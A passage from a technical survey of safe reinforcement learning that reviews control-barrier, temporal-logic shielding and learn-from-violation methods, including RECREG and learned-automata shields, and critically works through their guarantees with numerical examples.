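Two obstacles moved near the channel, and the program had no model of their motion. The robot therefore had no barrier against them, only a reward for keeping its distance, and collisions with them were allowed during training. Robots without the channel barrier kept further away from the obstacles because they could leave the channel to avoid them. Strictly enforcing one rule can thus make it harder for an agent to keep another rule that it has to learn from experience.

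Li and Belta evaluated each trained policy in 20 trials with the barriers active. Robots that had trained without barriers succeeded less often because they had learned routes outside the channel and got stuck at its edge when the barriers blocked them.

Cai and Vasile split the formula into a rule of the form "always safe", which the barrier enforces, and the rest of the task, which the robot learns from rewards. This second part may run forever, as when the robot must visit several places again and again. The robot has a separate pair of neural networks for each automaton state and switches pairs whenever the automaton changes state.

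They also deal with a common complication, which is that an action often affects danger only indirectly. A car's pedals change its speed first and its distance from the wall only afterwards. If *h* is simply the distance, its rate of change doesn't depend on the current action at all. Cai and Vasile therefore use an exponential barrier, which for the car requires

acceleration of *h* + *k*₂ × (rate of change of *h*) + *k*₁*h* ≥ 0.

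The car may then accelerate at no more than *k*₁*d* − *k*₂*v*. With *k*₁ = 1 and *k*₂ = 2, a car at 20 m/s and 30 m from the wall would have to brake at 10 m/s². Its brakes can deliver only 8 m/s², although that would stop it in 25 m.

Cai and Vasile add a heavily penalized slack variable to the inequality so that the quadratic program always has a solution. If the slack is always zero, the robot stays in the safe set with probability at least (1 − δ)^*n*, where *n* is the number of state components. For δ = 1% and *n* = 4, this is about 96%. If the slack is ever nonzero, the theorem gives only an approximate guarantee for a larger set, which can include states that violate the specification. For the car, this set may extend beyond the wall.

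Cai and Vasile penalize the robot for each correction in proportion to the correction's size, as some post-shields do. They store the action the robot proposed instead of the one it carried out. They also record the automaton as having entered an unsafe state, although the real robot never did.

### Timed visits to moving targets

Continuous time has no next step, so Cai and Vasile exclude the "next" operator, and rules about timing need another notation. In signal temporal logic, basic facts are inequalities about measured quantities, such as "the distance to the charger is at most 1 m", and operators have time limits. F[*a*,*b*] φ means φ holds at some time between *a* and *b* from now, and G[*a*,*b*] φ means it holds throughout that period.

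Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray enforce such formulas in every training episode in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*. Their barrier measures spare time instead of spare distance. For a single target, it is

*h* = τ − (*D* + *v*τ) / (*u* − *w*),

where τ is the time left, *D* the current distance to the target and *v* the target's top speed. The robot's own top speed is *u*, and *w* is the strongest disturbance, such as wind, that can slow it down. The formula assumes that the target flees at full speed while the wind always blows against the robot.

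Suppose a robot has 90 seconds to reach a charger 60 m away. The charger can move at 0.5 m/s, and the robot can count on making 1.5 m/s against the wind. In 90 seconds the charger could move 45 m farther away, so the robot may have to cover 105 m, which takes 70 seconds and leaves 20 to spare. If both stay where they are for the first 30 seconds, the worst-case distance falls to 60 + 30 = 90 m, but the robot needs all of its remaining 60 seconds to cover it and has to set off. Until then, it can mostly follow its learned policy, with corrections as the spare time runs low.

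If there are several targets, a program finds an order in which the robot can reach them all on time even in the worst case. Where possible, it chooses an order with fewer repeated visits, which leaves the robot more time to explore. It then calculates the spare time for each target, allowing for travel between the earlier ones, and uses the smallest value as the barrier. Every episode must start in a state from which such an order exists.

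Yüksel and colleagues call their method model-free, but only the learner is. It uses a standard algorithm that doesn't need to know the rewards or build a model of the environment. The barrier relies on a model in which the robot can choose its velocity directly, apart from a bounded disturbance. It also needs the limits on both speeds and the current positions and velocities of the targets, though not their future routes. A car doesn't fit this model because it can't stop or turn instantly. Yüksel and colleagues suggest adding the time needed for turning to the calculation, but leave a full analysis of such machines to later work.

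They tested two tasks in simulated episodes of 300 steps, with ten training runs each:

| Task | Formula | Episodes that satisfied it during training |
|---|---|---|
| Reach either of two moving chargers within every 90 steps | G[0,210] F[0,90] (charger 1 ∨ charger 2) | 99.56% |
| Stay with target 1 and later with target 2 for 10 steps each, and reach a moving charger within every 110 steps | F[0,60] G[0,10] target 1 ∧ F[150,180] G[0,10] target 2 ∧ G[0,190] F[0,110] charger | 95.2% |

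The robot broke the first formula in about one episode in 230 and the second in about one in 21. According to Yüksel and colleagues, it usually still reached its target, but slightly late. This happened when the robot's speed limit made the barrier condition impossible to satisfy and the program used slack. They prove that the delay is at most the slack divided by a constant, but the theorem doesn't bound the slack itself. A short delay may not matter if the robot reaches its charger with some battery left. It still violates the formula, however, so the deadline isn't the hard constraint that the method is meant to enforce.

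### How far the safe set can grow

The stopping distances suggest a cycle in which better data enlarge the safe set and a larger safe set provides more data. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) analyses where this cycle ends. Its uncertain model gives a set of possible next states for each state and action, and they assume that this set always includes the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the constraint and every possible next state also has an action in the zone.

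Their algorithm alternates between two steps:

1. It computes the largest feasible zone under the current model, working backwards from the violations as for a finite game.
2. The agent explores the whole zone, and the algorithm removes every possible next state that contradicts the new data.

The environment is deterministic, so a single visit shows where an action leads. But as in Sridharan and Yoo's work, the zone can grow only if visits inside it reveal something about actions outside it. Yang and colleagues make this connection with a smoothness assumption. The next states of two nearby state-action pairs can differ by at most *L* times the distance between the pairs, where *L* is the Lipschitz constant.

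Suppose the car's designer knows that braking is at least 4 m/s² at any speed, and measures 7 m/s² in tests at 10 m/s. If braking can change by at most 0.2 m/s² for each additional m/s of speed, it must be at least 5 m/s² at 20 m/s. This bound falls to the known minimum of 4 m/s² at 25 m/s, so the tests add no information above that speed. If the designer can only assume a limit of 0.5 instead of 0.2, the tests add no information above 16 m/s.

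The cycle stops when the zone provides no data that would improve the model and the model no longer permits a larger zone. Yang and colleagues call this state an equilibrium. The final zone can be smaller than the one that a designer with perfect knowledge would compute, as their experiments show:

| Simulated system | What the designer assumes | Rounds | Share of the true largest zone |
|---|---|---|---|
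| Cart with position and speed | The correct *L*, 1.73 | 8 | 100% |
| Cart | *L* = 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Cart | *L* = 2.00 | 2 | 1.08% |
| Cart | The correct *L*, but exact knowledge of a smaller starting region | 2 | 0.44% |
| Pendulum | Standard settings | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum | A less precise initial model | 6 | 10% |
| Unicycle near an obstacle | Standard settings | 10 | 96% |

None of the agents violated a constraint, but overestimating *L* by 16% reduced the cart's final zone from everything to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues advise starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the zone is large enough, without going below the true value. This is risky if the designer doesn't know the true value, because the zone can look large enough even when *L* is too low for the guarantee to hold. They also describe how to estimate *L* statistically from existing data, but this gives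 up certainty.

The pendulum's zone may also have stopped growing early because the algorithm doesn't remove every next state that contradicts the data. Removing them all is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general, so the algorithm removes only those that fail a simpler test. Even with this test, its running time grows with the cube of the number of state-action pairs, which restricts it to small systems.

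### What the theorems assume

Three other recent works also prove that an agent can stay safe while it learns about a continuous or unknown environment. They differ in what the agent has to learn, but their assumptions overlap with those of Yang and colleagues:

| Work | Unknown at the start | Safe start | Regularity | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | The exact next state, within known bounds | A non-empty feasible zone | Lipschitz constant | Runs can start in any state |
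| Prajapat and colleagues | The dynamics, apart from a bound on the noise | A set in which the agent can stay and move around | Known limit on the norm | None |
| Shinde and colleagues | Which states are unsafe | A set in which the agent can stay | Known limit on the norm | None |
| Brogat-Motte and colleagues | The dynamics and the probability of staying safe | At least one safe manoeuvre | Smooth probabilities | Return to a region from which a reset is possible |

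Prajapat and colleagues consider an agent that learns from one continuous run. It plans a manoeuvre that avoids danger and returns to the safe set under every model consistent with its data. Under at least one of these models, the manoeuvre must also pass through a place where the predictions are still uncertain. If the agent gets there, it collects data at that place. If it ends up elsewhere, the model that predicted it would get there must have been wrong along the way, and the agent learns from the deviation.

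With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent stays safe at all times and finishes exploring after a limited number of manoeuvres. By then it knows enough to use every policy that keeps a chosen margin from danger and is reachable through a continuous series of safe policies. The margin can't be arbitrarily small if the measurements are noisy. The restriction to a continuous series excludes some safe behaviour. For example, a motorcyclist can stop before a ditch or jump over it at full speed, but any attempt in between ends in the ditch. An agent that starts with stopping and changes its behaviour in small, safe steps never discovers the jump.

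The limit on the number of manoeuvres can be very high. If small errors grow by 20% per step, they are 38 times larger after 20 steps, so the agent needs a much more accurate model to plan that far ahead. In practice, the agent can limit its learning to what matters for its task. Prajapat and colleagues tested a version that does this on a simulated drone and a simulated racing car, with ten random seeds each. Its accumulated tracking error was about ten times smaller than that of an agent that explored first and one that didn't learn at all. Planning took about 32 milliseconds per decision for the car.

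Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, reverse what is known and unknown. Their robot knows the probabilities of its moves, including how often it skids, but not how dangerous each place is. It measures the danger as a number, such as the steepness of the ground, and predicts the values nearby with a Gaussian process. For a finite set of places, the robot adds a new one to its safe set only if it meets three conditions:

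- The danger there must be below the threshold.
- The robot must have a guaranteed way back to the initial safe set.
- It must also be able to get there without the risk of skidding into a place that fails either of the first two conditions.

The third condition matters because a harmless place is still out of reach if the only path to it runs along a cliff. Shinde and colleagues relax the method for continuous spaces to keep the computation manageable.

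Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025), in *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, assume the least about the dynamics. Their agent starts with one manoeuvre known to be safe and one known to end where a reset is possible, though these can be the same manoeuvre. The agent repeats each manoeuvre many times, estimates the probabilities of staying safe and of being able to reset, and then tries similar manoeuvres for which the lower confidence bounds on both probabilities are high enough. It needs resets so that it can repeat a manoeuvre from the same starting conditions and measure how much chance affects the result. Brogat-Motte and colleagues consider resets realistic for many drones and driving robots, at least during training, but a chemical reactor can often be reset only before an irreversible reaction begins.

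Their safety guarantee limits the probability of being in danger at each moment, but not over a whole run, so it is weaker than it may seem. Suppose the limit is 10% and there are ten equally likely runs, each in danger during a different tenth of the time. The manoeuvre meets the limit because nine of the ten runs are safe at every moment, but all ten runs violate the rule "never enter the unsafe region".

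The theorem also requires a lot of data. In one case that Brogat-Motte and colleagues work out, the number of repetitions per manoeuvre must grow with the cube of the number of rounds. Ignoring constants, 1,000 rounds would require a billion repetitions of each manoeuvre.

In their experiments, a simulated vehicle had to stay inside a square with a turbulent area and return to the centre after each manoeuvre. They compared different risk limits by testing how well the agent could predict the safety of 1,000 manoeuvres after 1,000 rounds. With a limit of 10%, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities was 0.70, whereas always guessing 50% would give at most 0.25. Without any limit, the error was 0.002. The 10% limit had kept the agent close to the manoeuvres it already knew, so it had almost no data about the others.

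## Starting with no model and learning from violations

Sometimes no safe set, transition graph or even rough model is available. The agent then has only the specification and a signal that marks each violation. It can't rule out a violation on its first action, because it can't yet tell which actions are dangerous. It can still avoid repeating its mistakes, and some methods limit how many it makes.

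### One violation for each harmful action

Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, proposed giving the agent, alongside its reward, a damage signal that is 1 if the last step caused damage and 0 otherwise. For a temporal-logic rule, a program can produce this signal by running the safety automaton and outputting 1 when the automaton enters its error state.

*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) starts with a bandit, where the agent permanently drops an action the first time it causes damage. The agent therefore never drops a harmless action, and each harmful action causes damage at most once.

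If a harmful action causes damage with probability *r* per try, the agent needs 1/*r* tries on average to discover that it is harmful. Castellano and colleagues define "exposure" as the number of times the agent tries harmful actions, whether or not damage follows, and prove that its expected value is at most the sum of 1/*r* over all harmful actions. For two harmful actions with risks of 0.5 and 0.01, the bound is 2 + 100 = 102 tries. Those tries cause only two damaging events, and the less risky action accounts for 100 of them because it rarely causes damage.

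The limit of one damaging event per harmful action stays the same however long training lasts, whereas a fixed risk per episode means the expected number of damaging events grows with every episode.

The strict rule fails if every action carries some risk. A drone whose motor fails once in a million steps would eventually drop every action that keeps it in the air. Castellano and colleagues instead let the designer choose an acceptable risk, and the agent drops an action only after a statistical test. Suppose the limit is 10%, and the agent drops an action once its record is 20 times more likely under a risk of 10% than under a risk of 5%. On average, the agent then keeps at least 95% of the actions with risks up to 5%, but it may try each harmful action about 146 times. An action just over the limit would cause about 15 damaging events before the agent dropped it, whereas the strict rule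 would drop it after one.

### When the damage comes later

In an MDP, an action can be harmful because it makes later damage unavoidable. Castellano and colleagues therefore let the agent mark a state-action pair as unsafe if it causes damage directly or leads to a state where the agent has already marked every action. This is the backward calculation of the winning region, except that the agent uses transitions it has experienced.

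Learning from violations takes more violations when each one comes long after the action that made it unavoidable. Suppose a drone can enter a one-way tunnel of ten cells that ends in a wall. After the first crash, the agent marks only the move out of the last cell. On its second flight, it reaches the last cell, finds no unmarked action there, and marks the move that brought it in. By then it is trapped, and it crashes again. Each flight marks one more move, so the drone crashes 11 times before it stops entering the tunnel. If a program stored the flight and went through it backwards after the first crash, it could mark all 11 moves at once.

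The marking rule also limits the number of violations in any finite environment. In an episode that ends in damage, the agent took an unmarked action the last time it had one. That action led either to damage or to a state with only marked actions, so the agent marked it too. Every damaging episode therefore adds at least one unsafe state-action pair to those already marked, so there can't be more such episodes than unsafe pairs. With 100 states and four actions, that is at most 400 episodes.

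This limit covers training from the first episode, provided that each episode starts where a safe strategy exists, the agent chooses unmarked actions whenever it has any, and the agent sees the full state of the product model. For a deadline with a 31-state automaton, the same environment has up to 12,400 pairs, so the limit may be too high to be of much use.

Castellano and colleagues bound the time needed to find all unsafe pairs instead. The expected number of sampled transitions is at most

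(*L* + 1) × *N*/ρ × log(*N* + 1),

where *N* is the number of state-action pairs, ρ is the smallest positive transition probability, and the lag *L* is the longest wait before damage can show. For 400 pairs, a ρ of 10% and a lag of ten steps, this is roughly 300,000 transitions. The theorem assumes that the agent can sample any pair at will, which a simulator may allow but a real drone doesn't.

They also prove that the agent can learn, independently of the reward, which pairs are unsafe, so the marks stay valid if its task changes. In their main simulation, a robot first learned where it could collide with walls and an obstacle, over two million episodes that started in random states. It then learned to reach a goal using only unmarked actions. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary Q-learning agent reached it in 49 after 20,000 episodes. The comparison leaves out the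 robot's collisions during the first two million episodes.

### Shields from learned automata

An agent that marks pairs one at a time learns nothing about states it hasn't visited. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) addresses this with automata learning, which infers a finite-state machine from recorded sequences.

A program arranges all the agent's episodes in a tree, where episodes with the same beginning share a branch. It then merges points in the tree whose recorded continuations don't contradict each other. If two corners of a maze have always produced the same observations after the same moves, the program treats them as one state, and the shield blocks a move at one corner if it caused a crash at the other. The merged tree is the abstraction, and the program uses it to solve the same kind of game as for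 the water tank. It repeats this as new episodes come in.

Early in training, there is so little data that almost any two points are compatible, and careless merging would block many safe actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if they share a recorded continuation of a minimum length. They also count an action as safe if the machine has no record of its result, so that the agent can do the exploration needed to improve the shield. The shield therefore doesn't protect the agent the first time it encounters a new kind of danger.

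The method assumes that the agent can observe all the randomness. In the water tank, for example, the program records the inflow and outflow at each step, and these determine the next level exactly. Waga and colleagues prove that the shield is safe once the learned machine covers all the real system's behaviour. They expect that coverage only in the limit, and only if the agent eventually tries every available action in sufficiently long episodes.

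The shield reduced the average number of training episodes with violations in all seven tasks tested, with 30 runs per task. In a car-racing simulation, the reduction was about 77%. On a 5 × 5 grid with another robot moving at random, the average fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. Training lasted 100,000 steps, so the shielded agent still had a violation about every 18 steps. Its final policy avoided violations in 73% of test episodes, compared with 80% for the unshielded agent, possibly because the shield had blocked useful exploration.

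The safe padding of Hasanbeig and colleagues did even worse on this grid, violating the specification in 7,322 training episodes. The padded agent had no reasonable initial belief about its moves, so it often found no action it considered safe, and then it explored as if it had no protection.

In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) drop the assumption that the agent can observe all randomness. Their program merges two points in the tree if the frequencies of what follows don't differ significantly, which gives an MDP with estimated probabilities. The first shield allows everything. Every 1,000 episodes, the program learns a new model and computes a new shield that looks two steps ahead.

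During training, the program treats an action with no recorded result as leaving the agent where it is. When it builds the final shield, it treats such an action as breaking the rule. This is sensible because trying an untested action provides useful data during training but only adds risk afterwards.

Their tests used 24 slippery grid worlds with pits. The safety-relevant observations included the terrain and any pits on neighbouring tiles, which helped the agents considerably. Even so, in a medium-sized world where the direct route ran past pits, all the agents kept falling in at first. The shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and the unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the smallest worlds of this type, and in worlds with pits further from the best routes, the shield made almost no difference.

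### RECREG's two policies

RECREG, from Goodall and Belardinelli, simultaneously trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy only to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. The backup policy takes over when the task policy proposes an action that is too risky.

Most reinforcement learning discounts later events, which would lead the backup policy to postpone violations instead of avoiding them. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a crash 200 steps away is penalized 13% as much as an immediate one. RECREG counts every violation equally, however late it occurs.

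At each step, the shield estimates the risk of taking the proposed action once and following the backup policy from then on. If this risk is below the limit for that step, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action. The limits for all steps must add up to no more than ε, the permitted risk for the whole episode. If ε is 5% and an episode has 100 steps, each step's limit could be 0.05%. For runs of unlimited length, the limits can shrink over time, for example from 3% at the first step to 0.03% at the tenth.

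According to Goodall and Belardinelli's theorem, the total risk stays within ε if the backup policy's own risk at the start is below ε. However, the proof adds up the limits for the steps where the task policy acts but leaves out any risk the backup policy takes before those steps.

Suppose ε is 5% and an episode has two steps with limits of 2.5% each. At the first step, every action has an immediate 4.9% risk, so the backup policy acts. At the second, the task policy can choose between a safe action and one with a 2.4% risk, and the shield allows both. If the agent takes the risky one, the total risk is

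1 − 0.951 × 0.976 = 7.2%.

The backup policy's risk at the start plus the sum of the limits is a valid bound. It is never more than 2ε, and it is ε if the backup policy can start without risk. A designer can therefore restore the guarantee by reserving part of the permitted risk for the start.

Equal limits are very strict, so Goodall and Belardinelli also describe a version that carries a remaining budget forward. After each step, it subtracts only the immediate risk and rescales the rest, as in the shortcut example where 5% became 4.04%. But it doesn't divide the budget among the possible next states. Suppose a coin toss leads either to a room where the backup policy has a 9.8% risk or to one where it has no risk. The average is 4.9%, so a 5% budget permits the toss, and the agent still has a 5% budget in the safe room. If it uses all of it, the total risk is 7.4%. The violation budgets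 of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prevent this by limiting the average budget over both rooms.

### Exact, model-based and model-free modes

RECREG has three modes, which differ in how the shield obtains the risk of an action.

The exact mode calculates it from the true transition probabilities. It is the only mode that protects the agent from the first action onward, with the corrected bound above. It needs the same knowledge as the probabilistic shields that block actions above a threshold, and only the rewards are unknown.

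The model-based mode estimates the transition probabilities from counts and calculates the risk over a finite horizon. It assumes that any action whose total risk exceeds the limit already exceeds it within that horizon. This is plausible for a car that can no longer stop before a wall, but not for a machine that has a tiny probability of breaking down at every step.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the estimates are good enough once the agent has visited every state-action pair often enough. The required number of visits grows like

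(*H*/ε′)² × |S| × ln(|A||S|/δ),

where *H* is the horizon, ε′ the tolerated error, δ the failure probability, and |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions. For a horizon of 10, an error of 0.01, 100 states, four actions and a failure probability of 0.05, this is

1,000² × 100 × ln(8,000) ≈ 900 million

visits per pair, before constants. The explicit formula in the proof gives about 157 million. For 400 pairs that makes 63 billion steps, or two years at 1,000 steps per second, which is roughly the speed the model-based mode reached in a grid world with 400 states.

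The guarantee covers none of these visits, although they must include the actions that lead straight to violations. The figures are also optimistic, because the error has to be smaller than each step's limit. A limit of 0.05% would require at least 400 times as many visits. The theorem also adds up failure probabilities over the steps of an episode. At δ = 0.05 it allows a 10% failure probability per step, so it guarantees nothing for episodes of ten steps or more.

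The model-free mode estimates the probability of a violation directly, without estimating transition probabilities. It keeps a separate estimate for each state, action and number of remaining steps. After each real step, it moves the estimate towards 1 if the step broke the rule, and otherwise towards the estimate for the next state with one step fewer remaining. This requires less computation, but no number of visits guarantees that the estimates are reliable. Their convergence depends on endless exploration, as it does for Hasanbeig and colleagues' cautious agent, and the shield hinders that exploration in the same way.

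In all three modes, the task policy learns to value blocked actions at zero, so that it stops proposing them. This works only if rewards are never negative. Otherwise, a blocked action valued at zero can look better than a permitted one with a slightly negative reward, so the designer has to shift all the rewards upwards first.

### What RECREG achieved

Goodall and Belardinelli compared RECREG with violation budgets, which also need the exact probabilities, and with several methods that limit the expected cost. One of these is PPO-Lag, which adjusts a penalty for violations during training. The table shows how often the agents kept the rule, followed by their average reward:

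| Method | Data buffer that must not run empty (threshold 96%) | Bridge over lava (95%) | Bombs and medics (99%) | Small Pac-Man (99%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECREG, exact | 95.1%; −21.4 | 100%; 1.00 | 99.7%; 26.3 | 99.7%; 0.995 |
| Violation budget | 99.0%; −26.0 | 97.8%; 0.93 | 98.5%; 19.0 | 99.3%; 0.97 |
| RECREG, model-based | 98.5%; −22.9 | 99.8%; 1.00 | 99.6%; 23.2 | 98.4%; 0.06 |
| RECREG, model-free | 96.1%; −21.7 | 99.8%; 1.00 | 97.9%; 26.5 | 89.4%; 0.91 |
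| PPO-Lag | 99.0%; −25.0 | 95.9%; 0.00 | 96.8%; 19.1 | 89.1%; 0.98 |

The exact mode earned more reward than the violation budgets in all four environments. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the extra choices an agent has to learn when it divides a budget among next states. The exact mode fell short on the buffer and the budgets fell short on the bombs, but both shortfalls are small enough to be due to chance.

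As the Pac-Man column shows, the agent did best when it had the transition probabilities. It almost always got the food and almost never met the ghost. The model-based agent was nearly as safe but collected the food in only about 6% of episodes. The model-free agent usually collected the food, but the ghost caught the agent in more than 10% of episodes, about as often as with PPO-Lag. Whether the model-free agent met the requirement for the bombs depends on the threshold, which Goodall and Belardinelli give as 99% with their results and 97.5% in their description of the environment.

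These figures are averages over the last 100 training episodes, so they exclude the early violations from which the model-based and model-free modes learned what was dangerous.

Both learning modes also benefit from having the specification in advance. The program has the automaton's transition table, so after each real step it can compute what would have happened if the automaton had been in any other state. With a 22-state automaton, one step provides 22 transitions to learn from. In the appendix's learning curves for such a rule, the model-free version learned slowly without the extra transitions and satisfied the rule much less reliably.

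### Neural models that predict violations

Counting visits also fails for tasks where the agent sees camera images. For these tasks, Goodall and Belardinelli combine RECREG with DreamerV3, which trains a neural network to predict the agent's next observation and reward. They add a prediction of whether the rule has been broken. Before each action, the program simulates 512 continuations of 30 or 50 steps and blocks the action if the estimated risk exceeds 1%.

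They compared this with DreamerV3 without any safety constraint and with approximate model-based shielding, their own earlier method. Each result averages five runs:

| Task and rule | Violation rate: no constraint / earlier shield / RECREG | Reward: no constraint / earlier shield / RECREG |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest: surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver | 0.179% / 0.020% / 0.025% | 2,440 / 2,480 / 2,700 |
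| Seaquest: keep enough oxygen, avoid hits, surface only with a diver | 0.053% / 0.042% / 0.044% | 2,440 / 2,350 / 3,140 |
| Simple robot: avoid hazards | 5.6% / 0.4% / 0.5% | 22.2 / 16.7 / 17.3 |
| Robot car: avoid hazards | 8.4% / 0.6% / 0.4% | 17.4 / 7.3 / 7.6 |

The neural shields cut violations by about 85% or more in three of the four tasks. In the fourth, the rule largely describes good play, so an agent trained only to get a high score mostly follows it even without a shield. Shielding also lowered the robots' rewards.

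RECREG's guarantee carries over to neural networks only if the predictions are accurate enough. Because small errors build up over an imagined run, the theorem requires the predicted probabilities for every state and action to be within ε′/*H* of the true ones. For an error of 1% over 30 steps, the limit is about 0.03% per step. No known number of training steps ensures this accuracy for a neural network.

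The agent can still be unsafe even if the model is calibrated on average, meaning that violations follow 1% of the time when it predicts a 1% risk. Suppose the model predicts a 0.5% risk for each of 100 actions. If 99 are harmless and one causes a crash half the time, the average risk is 0.5%, so the model is calibrated. But if the dangerous action earns the most reward, the task policy will learn to choose it every time, and the shield will allow it. Training for reward can therefore steer the agent towards actions whose risk the model underestimates.

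The network also has to learn to recognise violations from experience, so it has no examples to learn from until the agent has committed some. For the diver rule, it must keep track of how many steps ago the agent picked up the diver, because this version doesn't build the product model.

Even a perfect model wouldn't provide a useful guarantee with these settings. The limit is 1% per step, and a Seaquest episode can last 27,000 steps, so the limits can add up to 270. A bound above 1 on a probability is uninformative.

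### The case for learning from violations

These methods are worth using when nobody can build a model and the agent will learn by trial and error anyway. Without a shield, the agent may repeat the same mistake thousands of times. Even a shield that starts out allowing everything can prevent most violations, as it did in car racing.

The argument is strongest where a single violation does little harm, as in a simulator or with a slow robot that bumps into padded walls. It is much weaker for a drone that could crash into people, because even one violation is unacceptable.

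A designer can sometimes reduce the harm done during early learning by having the agent learn from a minor event that comes before a serious violation. Waga and colleagues did this in their car-racing test. They counted a violation when the car spun off the road indefinitely, but their shield learned to prevent the car from staying off the road for several steps in a row, which tended to happen first. A car can leave the road many times without harm while the shield learns where this happens. The designer still has to know which minor event to use, and the agent has no protection against a serious violation that comes without warning.
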